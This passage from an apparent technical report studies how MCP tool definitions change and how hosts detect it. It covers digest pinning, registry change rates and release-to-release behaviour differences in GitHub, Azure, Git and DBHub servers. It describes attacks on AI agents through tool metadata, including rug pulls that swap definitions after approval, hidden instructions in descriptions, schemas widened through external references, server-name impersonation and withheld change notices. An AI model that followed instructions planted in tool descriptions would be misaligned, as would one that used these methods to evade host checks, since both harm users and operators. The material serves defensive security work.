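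jkelly-dev1 recommends sorting and resolving but not folding, and accepts the extra false alarm. That seems right for a host that shows descriptions to people. A host could also keep a folded digest next to the strict one. If only the strict digest changes, the host knows that the difference is in something folding removes, and it can check automatically whether this is ordinary spacing before it interrupts anyone.

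### A schema stored somewhere else

None of the 20 digests caught the eighth harmful change. A `$ref` can contain a full web address, which means part of the schema is in a separate document. In jkelly-dev1's example, the schema of a tool called `attach_file` points to such a document, and someone edits that document. The tool may now accept arguments that nobody reviewed, but its definition is byte-for-byte the same. Hashing more fields or improving the canonicalization can't help, because the client never hashed the text that changed.

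A host can refuse to approve any tool definition that depends on an outside document, which is simple but blocks some legitimate tools. It can instead download the document, hash it along with the definition, and keep checking it for changes, but then it has to maintain its own collection of other people's schemas. For a consequence label, refusal looks like the better default, because an outside schema can change after the analyst has read it.

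The same limit applies to everything else outside the definition, since a digest of the definition covers only one of the five parts of a tool listed earlier. A later section discusses tools whose behavior changed while their digests still matched.

### Whether the missed changes affect the model

A digest can show that a field changed but not whether the change affects the agent. jkelly-dev1 tested the effect of five changes, all outside the name and description, with 60 calls each to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For each change, each model did the same task six times with the original definition and six times with the altered one.

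Most of the changes had no measurable effect. The imitation title didn't lead either model to the wrong tool, and the planted instruction didn't change which tool they called. The header mark made no difference either, apart from one odd call per model, which jkelly-dev1 treats as noise.

The models differed most on the widened schema, which added an argument for an outside web address. Claude refused to proceed all six times, while GPT called the tool every time. GPT left the new argument empty but included a ticket number that the approved schema didn't contain. A host therefore can't rely on the model to refuse a suspicious schema, whereas a digest flags the change whichever model is in use.

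GPT posted a reply in every trial, with or without the read-only hint. Claude looked up the ticket first and never reached the decision the test was meant to measure. The lack of a measured effect shouldn't reassure a host that bases its approval tiers on hints, because a false hint removes the approval prompt whether or not the model sees the hint.

The model often won't see a change outside a tool's name, description and input schema. Anthropic's interface for sending tools to a model accepts only those three fields and returns an error if the host includes any others, so a host has to drop the other fields or copy them into the description. jkelly-dev1 concludes that a digest of the description alone mainly leaves the operator open to deception, and the agent to a lesser extent. This is plausible, but it rests on one task per change and one model per company, and could easily fail to hold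 for other models.

### Unchanged does not mean safe

A matching digest proves that the definition is the same as the one the host stored. If that definition already contained a hidden instruction, the digest will still match. Similarly, if an analyst misreads the code of `archive_invoice` and labels it "deletes nothing", the wrong label will persist for as long as the definition stays the same.

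Signatures have a similar limit. Sharif warns that a malicious server operator can validly sign a harmful definition, and tells developers not to treat a signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

The first approval therefore matters a great deal, and the designs handle it differently. In Sharif's procedure, a client with no stored digest for a tool stores whatever arrives, a practice called trust on first use. This requires no effort from the user, but the client accepts anything that was already wrong. jkelly-dev1's client won't call a tool until someone has approved it.

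jkelly-dev1 also provides a separate scanner that looks for suspicious content at the moment of approval. It reports arguments that the client would copy into headers, references it can't resolve, and text that the approval dialog wouldn't display. The scanner can miss things, while the digest comparison is exact. jkelly-dev1 keeps the two results apart because a single combined status would leave the operator unsure what had gone wrong.

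### Which server the digest belongs to

A host has to store each digest under some identifier for the server. Two servers can send the same name, so the name a server sends, though the obvious choice, may not uniquely identify it.

jkelly-dev1 tested this with two servers. The second copied the first one's name and offered an identical definition of a tool that the operator had approved on the first. When the client filed digests under the server's name, it accepted the copy as already approved. The digest was no help, since every byte was correct. When the client filed digests under the command that launched the server, it treated the second server's tool as new and unapproved.

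Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's name and version are self-reported and unverified, and clients shouldn't rely on them for security decisions. A tool's name isn't enough to identify it either, because names only need to be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

The identity should therefore come from the host's own settings. This is the launch command for a local server and the web origin (the scheme, host name and port of its address) for a remote one. Sharif's draft indexes digests by the server's origin and the tool's name. The client should also standardize how it writes the origin, so that two spellings of one address don't produce two records.

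Bhatt and colleagues' pseudocode looks up past approvals by the tool's ID alone. A client built on it would have to make sure each ID belongs to one provider's key. Otherwise a second provider with its own valid key could claim an ID the user had already approved.

A launch command has the weakness described earlier for Cursor. It identifies a file by its location, so someone can replace the contents without changing the command. jkelly-dev1 accepts this because an updated server should keep its identity so that the client can compare its new definitions with the old ones. A host that wants to detect the file replacement can also hash the program file, except with a remote server, where it has no file to hash.

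### How long a change can go unnoticed

A digest detects a change only when the client fetches the definition and compares it. The protocol revision of July 28, 2026 changed when clients do this.

Before the revision, clients depended on notices from the server to learn that a tool list had changed. Notices still exist, but both sides now have to opt in. The server declares that it supports them, and the client opens a long-lived connection and asks for changes to the tool list. The notice doesn't identify the tool that changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare every digest. An honest developer's server will usually send the notice, but a developer carrying out a rug pull has a reason to withhold it.

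*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the accepted proposal behind the change, explains that many clients and servers struggle to keep such connections open. Even a client that receives notices can't distinguish a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. McCaffrey proposed that the server attach an expiry time to each list, as websites do for pages that a browser may store.

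That time is a number of milliseconds called `ttlMs`, and servers must now send it with every tool list. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client should consider its copy fresh as long as

$$\text{now} < t_{\text{received}} + \texttt{ttlMs}.$$

A value of zero makes the copy stale at once. After the copy expires, the client fetches the list again only when it next needs it, so an idle client may take much longer to find a change. A notice makes the copy stale immediately. A client may also fetch early if there are signs of a change, such as a call failing with an unexpected error.

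The server thus proposes how long the client should go without checking it. McCaffrey recognized that a malicious server could set a very long time, but considered the risk minimal because clients are free to ignore the value. They are, but a client that follows the recommendation is still exposed. The official Python kit rejects values above 24 hours, but a server can still propose a full day.

jkelly-dev1 measured the effect with a server that sent an honest list once and then switched to an altered one. The server asked for five minutes of freshness. The client reached a point where it would call the tool every 30 seconds, 12 times in all. The requests for the list were real, while the clock and the tool calls were simulated.

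| Client's rule | Lists fetched | Calls allowed after the switch | Calls refused | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the server's five minutes | 2 | 9 | 2 | 300 seconds |
| Accept at most 60 seconds | 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Fetch before every call | 12 | 0 | 11 | 30 seconds |

A 60-second limit prevented eight of the nine unsafe calls with half as many fetches as the strictest rule. Fetching before every call is manageable for a server with four tools, but jkelly-dev1 considers it unreasonable for one with four hundred. Servers built with the Python kit send a caching hint of zero unless the developer changes it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so this choice may not come up for many servers.

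A stored copy of the tool list has the same mixed effect as ChatGPT's frozen one. It keeps the model from seeing hidden instructions in a new description, and the digest comparison can stop them once the client fetches the new list. But if the server's code changed too, the stored copy delays the warning.

Some other caching rules can lengthen the delay. A server may mark its list as public, which lets a shared gateway store it and pass it on to many users. Each client starts counting when it receives its copy, so the gateway's delay and the client's can add up unless the gateway shortens the cache lifetime it passes on. A client may also keep using an expired copy if it can't fetch a new one. That is sensible for a tool that looks up the weather, but a host that uses digests to protect its labels should stop running calls automatically until it has checked again.

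Long lists can arrive in several pages, each with its own expiry time. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages match if the list changes between requests, so a client that needs a consistent snapshot has to start again from the first page. The list may also depend on the user's credentials. A host should compare only lists fetched with the same permissions, or it may treat a difference in access as a change in the tools.

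The revision did add a rule that a server's tool list may change over time but must not vary from one connection to another or as a side effect of other requests. The Deadbugz server, which sent its malicious definitions only after three tool calls, appears to break this rule. The rule gives a host good reason to distrust any server whose list changes in response to the host's calls, though it won't stop an attacker.

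Even if a client fetches the tool definition immediately before a call, the server can still change before the call runs, which is the gap Kim and Kang pointed out.

### Proposals for digests and versions in the protocol

A tool definition in the July 2026 revision has no field for a version or a digest, so most of the ETDI check can't run on an ordinary definition. A host can still detect a change by computing its own digest, but it can't tell a declared new release from an unannounced edit or a return to an older version.

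Two formal proposals to change MCP, called SEPs, would address this. SEP-1766 concerns tool digests, and SEP-1575 concerns tool versions. Neither has become part of the protocol. On May 1, 2026, MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026) described the digest proposal as open and unmerged. In late November, Model Context Protocol's official list of accepted and final SEPs included McCaffrey's cache proposal but neither of these two.

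SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest, a widely used kind of hash, for every tool. MCP Hangar, which makes software for supervising MCP servers, decided to build support for it before any decision on the standard. In its design, an administrator approves each digest, because the developers considered it a security risk to accept the first one automatically. An organization can choose whether a mismatch is logged, triggers a warning or blocks the tool, and it can set a separate policy for servers that publish no digest. By May the team had finished the code that computes and checks digests.

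A published digest would give clients and servers a common way to refer to one exact definition. The client would still need to hash the definition itself, because a server could send a new definition with the old digest attached. The steps in Sharif's draft have the client compare the stored digest with the one that arrives with the tool, but don't explicitly tell it to recompute the digest from the definition, so a client could follow them and miss the change.

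That draft is also far from being a standard. In March 2026, Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and he updated it on August 21. It is an individual draft that expires on February 22, 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. It needs revision to fit the current protocol, because clients and servers under Sharif's scheme agree on their security settings during MCP's opening handshake, which MCP's July revision removed three weeks before Sharif's update.

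## The official MCP registry: how often published entries change

A host that ties its labels to digests must reanalyze a tool whenever its digest changes, so the amount of work depends on how often tools change. In 2026, two researchers measured how often entries in the official MCP registry change, and another group compared the tools in successive releases of several hundred servers. None of them tested whether the same call to a tool had started to have a different effect.

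### What an entry contains

A registry entry gives a server's name, its version, a short description and a way to reach it, either a package to install or a web address. It doesn't contain tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Kraishan looked through all 72,606 version records in August 2026 and found none. If the developer of `archive_invoice` adds the `purge` field and publishes a new release, the entry may show only a higher version number. If the server is remote, the developer can make the same change without updating the entry.

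Developers can't edit a version after publishing it, according to the MCP Registry's documentation. To change even one word of the description, they have to publish a new version with a new version string. The registry recommends semantic versioning but accepts almost any string.

Lane (2026) found in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* that 96.9% of version strings follow the recommended format. But version numbers and the registry's "deprecated" status both apply to the whole server, so a developer who wants to retire one tool has nowhere in the registry to mark it.

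Lane also found that 59.5% of the 20,359 servers then in the registry had published only one version. The percentage of servers that "changed" therefore depends heavily on whether the total includes these single-version servers. It also matters whether the researcher counts servers or versions. In *MCP Registry Census*, Sinha (2026) counted 84,241 version records on August 28 but only 25,423 servers, one of which had 1,175 versions.

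### Eighty-nine days of snapshots

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Bharti's software read the whole registry every four hours and saved a copy if anything had changed, which produced 120 copies over 88.6 days. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and 19,099 different server names appeared in at least one copy.

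For every server in every copy, Bharti computed one digest of the whole canonicalized entry and another of the description alone. This description is the registry's summary of the server, of at most 100 characters. It is separate from the tool descriptions that a server sends in `tools/list`, and the model doesn't use it to choose tools.

| Days after the start | Entries that had changed | Descriptions that had changed |
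|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 19.1% | 6.9% |

An entry counts as changed if any field differed from its starting state at any point, even if the developer later reversed the edit. A new version number is enough, which probably explains most of the gap between the two columns, since many releases don't change the description.

The 30-day figure for entries is the most reliable. The data contain three separate 30-day periods, with results of 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figure comes from nine heavily overlapping periods that all began when the registry was small, and Bharti treats it only as a weak trend.

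A small share of servers accounted for most of the changes. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could compare across at least ten intervals, 75.2% never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61.2% of all changes. New servers also changed more often than old ones. In a group that Bharti followed from arrival through the tenth week, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

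"Never changed" means only that the registry entry stayed the same on the days Bharti observed it. A server's behavior can change without a new entry or even a new version. *ProbeID* (2026) reports seven tools whose answers drifted while every server kept its version number.

Bharti also recorded 778 cases in which an entry disappeared and later returned, and in 43 of them the entry had changed. Brief faults in the registry or in the copying probably caused most of the disappearances. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, so a stranger couldn't simply claim an abandoned name, but Bharti had no data on whether any server had changed owners. A host that files labels under registry names should compare digests when a name returns rather than assume that the old label still applies.

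### Why a daily rate overstates the change

On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by compounding, as with interest on a loan. If each entry has a 1.465% chance of changing every day, the share that has changed at least once after 30 days is

$$1-(1-0.01465)^{30}\approx 0.358,$$

or 35.8%. The same formula gives 58.7% after 60 days and 73.1% after 89. Bharti measured 11.9%, 16.3% and 19.1%, so the prediction is three times too high after a month and almost four times too high after three.

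The daily rate is correct, but compounding it wrongly assumes that every server is equally likely to change. In a registry of 100 servers where one publishes a new version every day and the others never do, the daily rate is 1%. Compounding predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one will have. Changes in the real registry are also unevenly distributed, though less extremely, with 15,805 changes across only 4,652 servers.

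The compounded prediction is wrong, but publication dates can seem to confirm it. At the end of the study, 36.7% of entries had a current version less than 30 days old, which is very close to the prediction. But this figure includes servers that had just joined the registry and hadn't changed. The date also resets with each new version, so it doesn't give a server's age. Bharti relied on that date in the first analysis and got a plausible but entirely wrong result.

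A host operator who trusted the compounded rate would expect half of all entries to change within about 47 days, and might set every label to expire after 47 days. Most of the re-checks would then be of entries that had not changed.

Estimating the daily count from the monthly share fails too. In the first version of the paper, Bharti used the 3.3% of descriptions that change in a month to estimate that a scanner would have to re-check about 20 a day. A direct count for the last 30 days of the study gave 38.7 a day. The monthly share leaves out servers that arrive partway through the month and counts a server once however often it changes. An operator needs the share to judge how likely an old description is to be out of date, and the daily count to plan the re-checking work.

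### A year of version histories

Kraishan used a single snapshot from August 2026 but read each server's whole version history, which went back as far as September 2025. Of the 21,643 servers in the snapshot, 8,900 had more than one version. For those servers, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and web addresses with those of the version before it.

| What happened at least once | Share of the 8,900 servers |
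|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| A "silent" change | 40.6% |
| A new package or address alongside the old ones | 21.0% |
| Removal of a package or address | 15.7% |
| A move of the remote address to a different host | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure mostly measures how often developers edit a one-line summary, so it can't serve as a rate of behavioral change. Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its "meaning or destination" changes, and puts every rewritten description in this category. A corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new warning that the server deletes files. Descriptions changed on 3,242 servers, about nine in ten of those with a silent change. Every silent change also came with a new version string, because the registry doesn't allow an edit without one. Kraishan calls these changes silent because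 the server's name stays the same and nothing alerts users who have already installed it.

Moves to a different host are fewer but matter more for a label. For 370 servers, the entry kept its name but its address changed to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these were ordinary migrations, which seems right, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover. An analyst who inspected the service at the old address has no evidence about the service at the new one. Kraishan recommends that clients ask for consent again after such a move, and it would also be sensible to re-analyze the service then.

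Few addresses change over a single month. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the registry on October 24 and looked up their entries again in late November. Of these, 984 still listed the same address, six listed a different one, one no longer had a suitable address, and nine had disappeared from the registry. One of the six new addresses differed only by an added parameter.

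Kraishan also reports that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan takes this to mean that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed that same day. The data don't support that reading, because the median counts days from when the developer first published the server, not from when a user installed it, and excludes servers that never changed. A simpler explanation is that developers publish an entry, notice a mistake and correct it within hours, which would fit Bharti's finding that new servers change most.

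### How 11.9% and 51.1% can both be right

The two headline figures look contradictory, but Bharti and Kraishan measured different things.

| | Bharti | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the percentage | All those in the registry at the start of the period | Only those with more than one version |
| Time covered | 30 days | Each server's whole history, up to 11 months |
| What counts as a change | Any field, including the version number | Description, packages or addresses |
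| Result | 11.9% | 51.1% |

Most of the difference comes from the first two rows. Kraishan leaves out servers with a single version, since they can't have changed. With them included, the 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the registry, much closer to Bharti's 19.1% after 89 days. The match is partly coincidence, because Kraishan covers a longer period and Bharti counts more kinds of change.

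Description changes allow a fairer comparison because both researchers counted them separately from other changes. Kraishan's count comes to 15% of all servers over their whole history, compared with Bharti's 6.9% in 89 days. Kraishan's figure includes the corrections developers make just after publishing. Many servers had passed that stage before Bharti's comparison began, and the comparison could miss an edit made within hours of the first version if both versions appeared between two of Bharti's copies.

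If someone labeled a random server from the registry a month ago, there is about a one in eight chance that its entry has changed since. The chance is much higher for a server that appeared last week, or for one whose maintainers publish every few days.

### Tool definitions across releases

Measuring how often the tools themselves change requires looking at the servers' own releases. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCPEvol-Bench* for servers on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. They gathered server names from npm, GitHub and two catalogs of MCP servers, Smithery and ModelScope, and downloaded 1,461 projects with their past versions. After removing those they couldn't get running, they had 515 servers with 9,273 versions and 6,436 different tools.

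They then compared each server's first tools with its latest version. Developers had changed 54.6% of those tools, modifying 32.5% and removing 22.1%. The most common change was an edit to a tool's description, followed by the addition of a new tool, then edits to parameter descriptions and new optional parameters. The `purge` field in the invoice example would be a new optional parameter, so one of the four most common types of change can hide a deletion.

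The 54.6% figure covers each server's whole life, from its first version to its latest, rather than a fixed period. These servers averaged 18 versions, while most servers in the official registry have only one. The sample also excludes projects that no longer ran. The figure therefore describes servers with active developers and would be too high for the registry as a whole. It may still be a fair guide for a host whose users mostly choose well-maintained servers.

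It also doesn't give a rate of wrong labels. Many of the modified tools probably had the same effects as before, and some tools with unchanged definitions may have behaved differently. Removed tools are a smaller concern, because a host can delete the label along with the tool. New tools arrive with no label, and servers seem to gain tools far more often than they lose them. Bharti found 248 increases and 17 decreases among 861 servers that state their number of tools in the registry description.

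An edited description can change what an agent does even if the tool's code stays the same. Lane argues that a tool description is part of the prompt, so rewriting one sentence may alter the behavior of every agent that reads it, and a schema check would not detect the change. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of effect by having a language model make realistic edits to 123 servers, with instructions to keep the original functions working. They gave 12 models the same 201 tasks before and after the edits. After five rounds of edits, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. Adding new tools and rewriting descriptions hurt performance the most.

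In one of their examples, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original definition, it passed the city names to the ticket tool and got every train between the two cities. The edit added a mention of another tool that could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. Both tools only read data before and after the edit, so a "reads data" label would have stayed correct even though the agent's calls changed. A similar edit to a file-deletion tool could lead an agent to delete more or fewer files while the tool's label remained accurate.

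Liu and colleagues also monitored 1,869 remote servers on Smithery every week for three months. The share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute the failures mainly to compatibility problems that arose as the servers changed, though they saw only the error messages. A server that comes back after a failure may be running new code, so a host could reasonably re-analyze it when it returns.

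### Choosing which entries to check again

An operator who can't afford to re-check everything might start with the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this policy on the registry data:

1. Count each server's changes during the first 44 days.
2. Rank the servers by that count and select the top 5%.
3. See how many of the servers that changed in the remaining days were in the selected group.

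Bharti then repeated the test with a 60-day first period. In one test, the selected 5% of servers included 26.0% of those whose entries later changed in any way, but only 19.3% of those whose descriptions changed. In the other, the figures were 29.4% and 21.5%. A random 5% would include about 5%, so the ranking helps, but it still misses about four out of five servers whose descriptions changed. These figures leave out servers that arrived after the ranking. With those counted, the selected 5% included only 9% to 12% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

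The ranking fails because too few servers had changed their descriptions, even though past changes help predict later ones. Among servers present throughout the study, 13.8% of those that changed their description in the first half did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description in the first 44 days, and a 5% budget has room for 609. An operator with a bigger budget would have to fill the extra places with servers that all score zero. In Bharti's test, those servers were selected by the order of their names.

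Another option is to rank servers by apparent risk. Kraishan ran a security scanner over the servers' code and found that the odds of a serious finding were about three times as high for servers with a silent change as for other servers with several versions. But only 56% of the findings Kraishan sampled and checked by hand were real, and careless development may explain both the findings and the frequent edits. An operator could use this association to decide which servers to examine first, but not to justify skipping the rest.

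### Content binding and a periodic sweep

Bharti recommends content binding rather than a ranking. Here, that means tying each verdict to a digest of the description it was based on. Computing a digest takes almost no compute, so the operator can do it for the whole registry at every update and run the more demanding analysis only on entries that changed. In July, about 39 of the nearly 19,000 descriptions changed each day.

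Bharti adds a *periodic sweep*, which re-checks every entry on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone has noticed a change. If there are $N$ entries and each needs a check every $C$ days, the daily workload is

$$\frac{N}{C}.$$

No verdict can then be out of date for more than $C$ days if each check reads current text. The registry has more than doubled since Bharti's study ended, to 49,562 entries in the October snapshot that Wang and colleagues used. The work required for a sweep grows in proportion.

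| Registry size | Checks a day, weekly sweep | Checks a day, 30-day sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 18,966 (July 28, 2026) | about 2,700 | about 630 |
| 49,562 (October 24, 2026) | about 7,100 | about 1,650 |

In July, a weekly sweep would have needed about 70 times as many checks as content binding, nearly all of them on text that hadn't changed. If the digest comparison works and covers every entry, the sweep finds few additional edits. It is still useful as a backup when an update fails, and it lets an operator recheck old verdicts with a better analysis method.

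The reason to sweep is stronger for consequence labels, because a digest of the registry entry can't detect changes to a tool's code, configuration or remote service. A sweep can detect them only if it examines the code or tests the tool again, since rereading the same 100-character description every week would find nothing. Each of these deeper checks takes more work, and some servers don't start at all. Of 400 npm servers drawn at random for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, only 195 ran.

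A single host needs far fewer checks than someone who scans the whole registry, because its $N$ is only the number of tools its users have connected. A host with 300 tools would need about 43 checks a day to cover them all weekly. If 100 of those tools run automatically and the other 200 already prompt the user, the host could halve this to about 21 checks a day by checking the first group weekly and the second every 30 days.

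### Verdicts that were out of date when issued

Both methods assume that a verdict was right when it was made. Bharti found that verdicts from mcpindex.ai, Bharti's own commercial scanner, were often wrong even then. The scanner uses a language model to screen registry descriptions for security problems. It stored a digest with each verdict, but nobody had compared those digests with the current registry until this study.

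When Bharti did so on July 28, 747 of 18,543 verdicts, or 4%, referred to a description that was no longer current. In 368 cases, the developer had changed the description after the verdict. In the other 379, the description had changed before the scanner assessed it, but the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

Expiry dates would have been almost useless here, since only 13 of the 747 stale verdicts had passed theirs. The digest comparison found both kinds of stale verdict, but Bharti's first count of 781 included 34 false alarms. The scanner had removed spaces from the ends of each description before hashing it, while the new check hashed the raw text. A host has to use the same canonicalization for every later comparison as it used when it stored the digest.

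Bharti changed the scanner so that it marks a verdict as stale as soon as the digests differ, but keeps any warning in place until the new check. The scanner also no longer assesses copies of the registry more than 24 hours old, and it re-checks old verdicts during a regular sweep. Bharti hasn't released the verdict data, so nobody else can reproduce the verdict counts, and another scanner might have a very different share of verdicts that were stale when issued. The registry figures are easier to check because Bharti published the data and code behind them.

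The same mistake is easy to make with a consequence label. An analyst might read the source code of release 1.4.2 of the invoice server while the host installs 1.5.0, which deletes originals. The label would be wrong before the first call, even though it carried today's date. Before first using the label, the host can prevent this by comparing the digest of the analyzed code with that of the code it is about to run.

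## GitHub, Azure and database servers: the same call with a different effect

The registry studies counted changes in what developers publish about their servers. Kim and Kang tested whether a new release changes the effect of an existing call. For each of four MCP servers, they sent the same tool call to an older and a newer official release and recorded what the code tried to do. They ran the servers' code unmodified but used local programs in place of GitHub and Azure, so the tests created no real repositories or cloud resources.

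In each of the four pairs, the newer release had fixed a security flaw or adopted a safer default, so the results show how a label can fail but not how often.

### GitHub: what a missing field means

GitHub's MCP server has a tool called `create_repository`. The caller has to supply a name and can set `private` to true or false. In version 1.3.0, a call that left out `private` created a public repository. The tool's definition described the field as "Whether repo should be private" and gave no default, so anyone who labeled the tool from its definition had to guess what it was.

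SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed the opposite default, private, in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* on June 15, 2026, and GitHub merged the change the same day. The stated reason was that agents could create public repositories by accident and expose source code, configuration and commit history. In the code change GitHub published, one line makes a missing value count as true, and two others add the new default to the tool's description and schema. GitHub (2026) released version 1.4.0 two days later, and its README documents the new default.

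The label that a call deserves depends on both the version and the argument:

| Value of `private` | Version 1.3.0 | Version 1.4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Creates data; publishes | Creates data |
| true | Creates data | Creates data |
| false | Creates data; publishes | Creates data; publishes |

A host might run calls labeled "creates data" automatically and ask a person before publishing anything. Under that policy, a call that gives only a name needs approval in 1.3.0 but not in 1.4.0. A call with `private: true` is safe in both versions because the default applies only when the field is missing. Kim and Kang confirmed this in their tests.

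A new repository is nearly empty, so most of the harm comes later, when the agent uploads code to it. A host may have labeled the upload tool "changes data" on the assumption that the repository is private. If the first call made the repository public by default, the upload tool's label is wrong too.

PolicyLayer, a company that sells a proxy for controlling tool calls, gives the whole tool a single label. PolicyLayer's *create_repository* rates the tool in version 1.3.0 as a "Write" with medium risk, on the grounds that creating a repository is reversible and deletes nothing. The company bases this rating on the tool's name and description, without considering whether the repository will be public. It recommends a rate limit, but that wouldn't stop an agent from creating a single public repository, and nobody can reverse publication once a stranger has copied the code. For a call that specifies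 only a repository name, the rating is too mild under 1.3.0 and about right under 1.4.0.

### Why a rollback can be worse than an upgrade

An upgrade from 1.3.0 to 1.4.0 does little harm. At worst, someone who wanted a public repository gets a private one and has to change the setting.

A rollback to 1.3.0 is more dangerous. Suppose a model reads the 1.4.0 definition, which states that an omitted field means private, and correctly leaves the field out to create a private repository. The call is valid under both versions, but if it reaches a server running 1.3.0, that server creates a public repository.

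With other tools the upgrade is the dangerous step, as when a new release of `archive_invoice` starts to delete originals. A host should therefore check its labels after every upgrade or rollback. If it checks only after upgrades, it will miss rollbacks, when operators are likely to be in a hurry and to assume that the old release is safe because it ran before. A host that keeps a separate label for each release can reuse the 1.3.0 label after a rollback to 1.3.0.

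An agent can also move to an older release without anyone deciding to roll back. The installation examples in GitHub's README don't specify a version of the Docker image (a packaged copy of the server). Docker normally uses the copy already on the machine and downloads the current one only if there is none. Two colleagues with identical configuration files can therefore run different releases, and an agent that switches between their machines may get different defaults.

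### Azure: a safe value that the old code couldn't accept

According to Microsoft's documentation, the Azure MCP Server lets an agent create and list Redis resources. Redis is a fast data store that many applications use. An Azure setting controls whether it accepts connections from the public internet. Wang (2025), in *Introducing the PublicNetworkAccess property to Azure Managed Redis*, advises customers to turn public access off and connect through a private network.

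In version 2.0.0-beta.31 of the server, the tool always requested public access. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 added an option called `public-network-access`, which is off by default. Kim and Kang compared the two versions using 30 resource names and left the option out each time. The newer version sent Azure requests to disable public access, while the older one sent requests to enable it.

This is less serious than a public repository because an outsider would normally still need credentials to read the data. It is also harder to label, because a scheme that lists only reading, changing, deleting, spending and publishing has no obvious term for opening a network path to a private data store. Both versions might therefore get the same label.

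An explicit argument also gives less protection than it does with GitHub. Version beta.31 has no option to turn public access off, and Kim and Kang classify the result of sending that option as unknown. The old server might reject the unfamiliar argument, which would be safe, or ignore it and open the store anyway. A host that writes safe values into its calls must also check that the release running them supports those values.

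Both versions were previews. The stable release followed 40 betas, according to Microsoft's *New Major Release — Azure MCP Server 2.0.0*, and Microsoft (2026) announced it on April 10. Someone who installed only stable releases would never have run beta.31. But many users may not choose their releases. According to Microsoft's *CHANGELOG* (2025), the server updated itself by default in August 2025, and new releases came out twice a week. At that pace, a label could be several releases out of date within two weeks.

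Some release announcements give a useful warning. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server 3.0 stable release* (October 14, 2026) advertises "stronger security defaults", so a host operator should check what the server now does when a call omits an argument.

### Git and DBHub: new behavior behind the same definition

In the GitHub and Azure cases, the developers changed the tool's definition along with its code, so a host that compared definition digests would have detected the change. The other two servers kept the same definition for the tool.

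The reference Git server is an example server from the Model Context Protocol project for working with Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Its `git_diff` tool shows the differences between versions. Labeling it "reads data" would have been inaccurate for release 2025.11.25, which passed one argument to Git without checking whether Git would treat it as a command option. A carefully chosen value could make the tool write a file and overwrite an existing one. Kim and Kang sent such a call three times to each of releases 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18. The older release created a harmless test file each time, and the newer one rejected every call.

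DBHub is a server from Bytebase that gives agents access to databases. An operator can put it in read-only mode, and a host might reasonably run its queries automatically in that mode. But in version 0.22.2, a call could change the database even in read-only mode. DBHub checked the text of each command to determine whether it was a read, and it let through a kind of command that can either read a setting or change it. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five runs.

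A call of this kind still changed the database in version 0.22.5, so the fix came in a patch release. A host that re-analyzes tools only after major releases would have missed it.

A "reads data" label on either older release was wrong from the start. The fix made the label correct, and a rollback would make it wrong again. An analyst might easily have missed both flaws, since the developers had missed them too. Both projects later published security advisories. An advisory is a reason for a host to re-analyze a tool even if the tool hasn't changed, because its existing label may have been wrong all along.

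### OpenClaw: the same tool in another session

Kim and Kang tested an MCP server for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One of its tools lists the tasks in the current session, which is the server's record of one continuing connection. Versions 1.6.0 and 1.7.0 of the server sent the same definition for this tool, and the difference in this test came from the session rather than the release.

A small model running locally asked for the task list in an empty session. Before the call ran, the connection dropped and the client reconnected to a different session, where the researchers had placed one task. The call returned that task in all three runs. In three runs where the researchers kept the call in its original session, it correctly returned an empty list. The tool definition and the arguments were the same in every run.

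The label "reads data" stayed accurate, but it doesn't show whose data the tool reads. If the two sessions had belonged to different people, the agent would have read someone else's tasks. With a tool that deletes tasks, the same error could have removed tasks from the wrong person's list. An approval should therefore record the account and session as well as the tool.

MCP's July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, as GitHub (2026) noted when it updated its own server. Each user's tasks still need to be kept separate from other users' tasks. If a server now takes a session identifier as an ordinary argument, the host can at least check it before the call runs.

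### Changes while a call is waiting

A server can change while a call waits for approval, so a label that was correct when the model chose the tool and its arguments can be wrong by the time the server executes the call.

Kim and Kang tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the approval system in Codex, and a tool they had built for the purpose:

1. The tool took an optional recipient. Its first definition specified a safe default, so the model formed a call with no arguments.
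2. Codex held the call until it received permission.
3. During the wait, the server switched to a new version with a different default recipient and notified the client that its tool list had changed.
4. Permission arrived, and Codex sent the original call.

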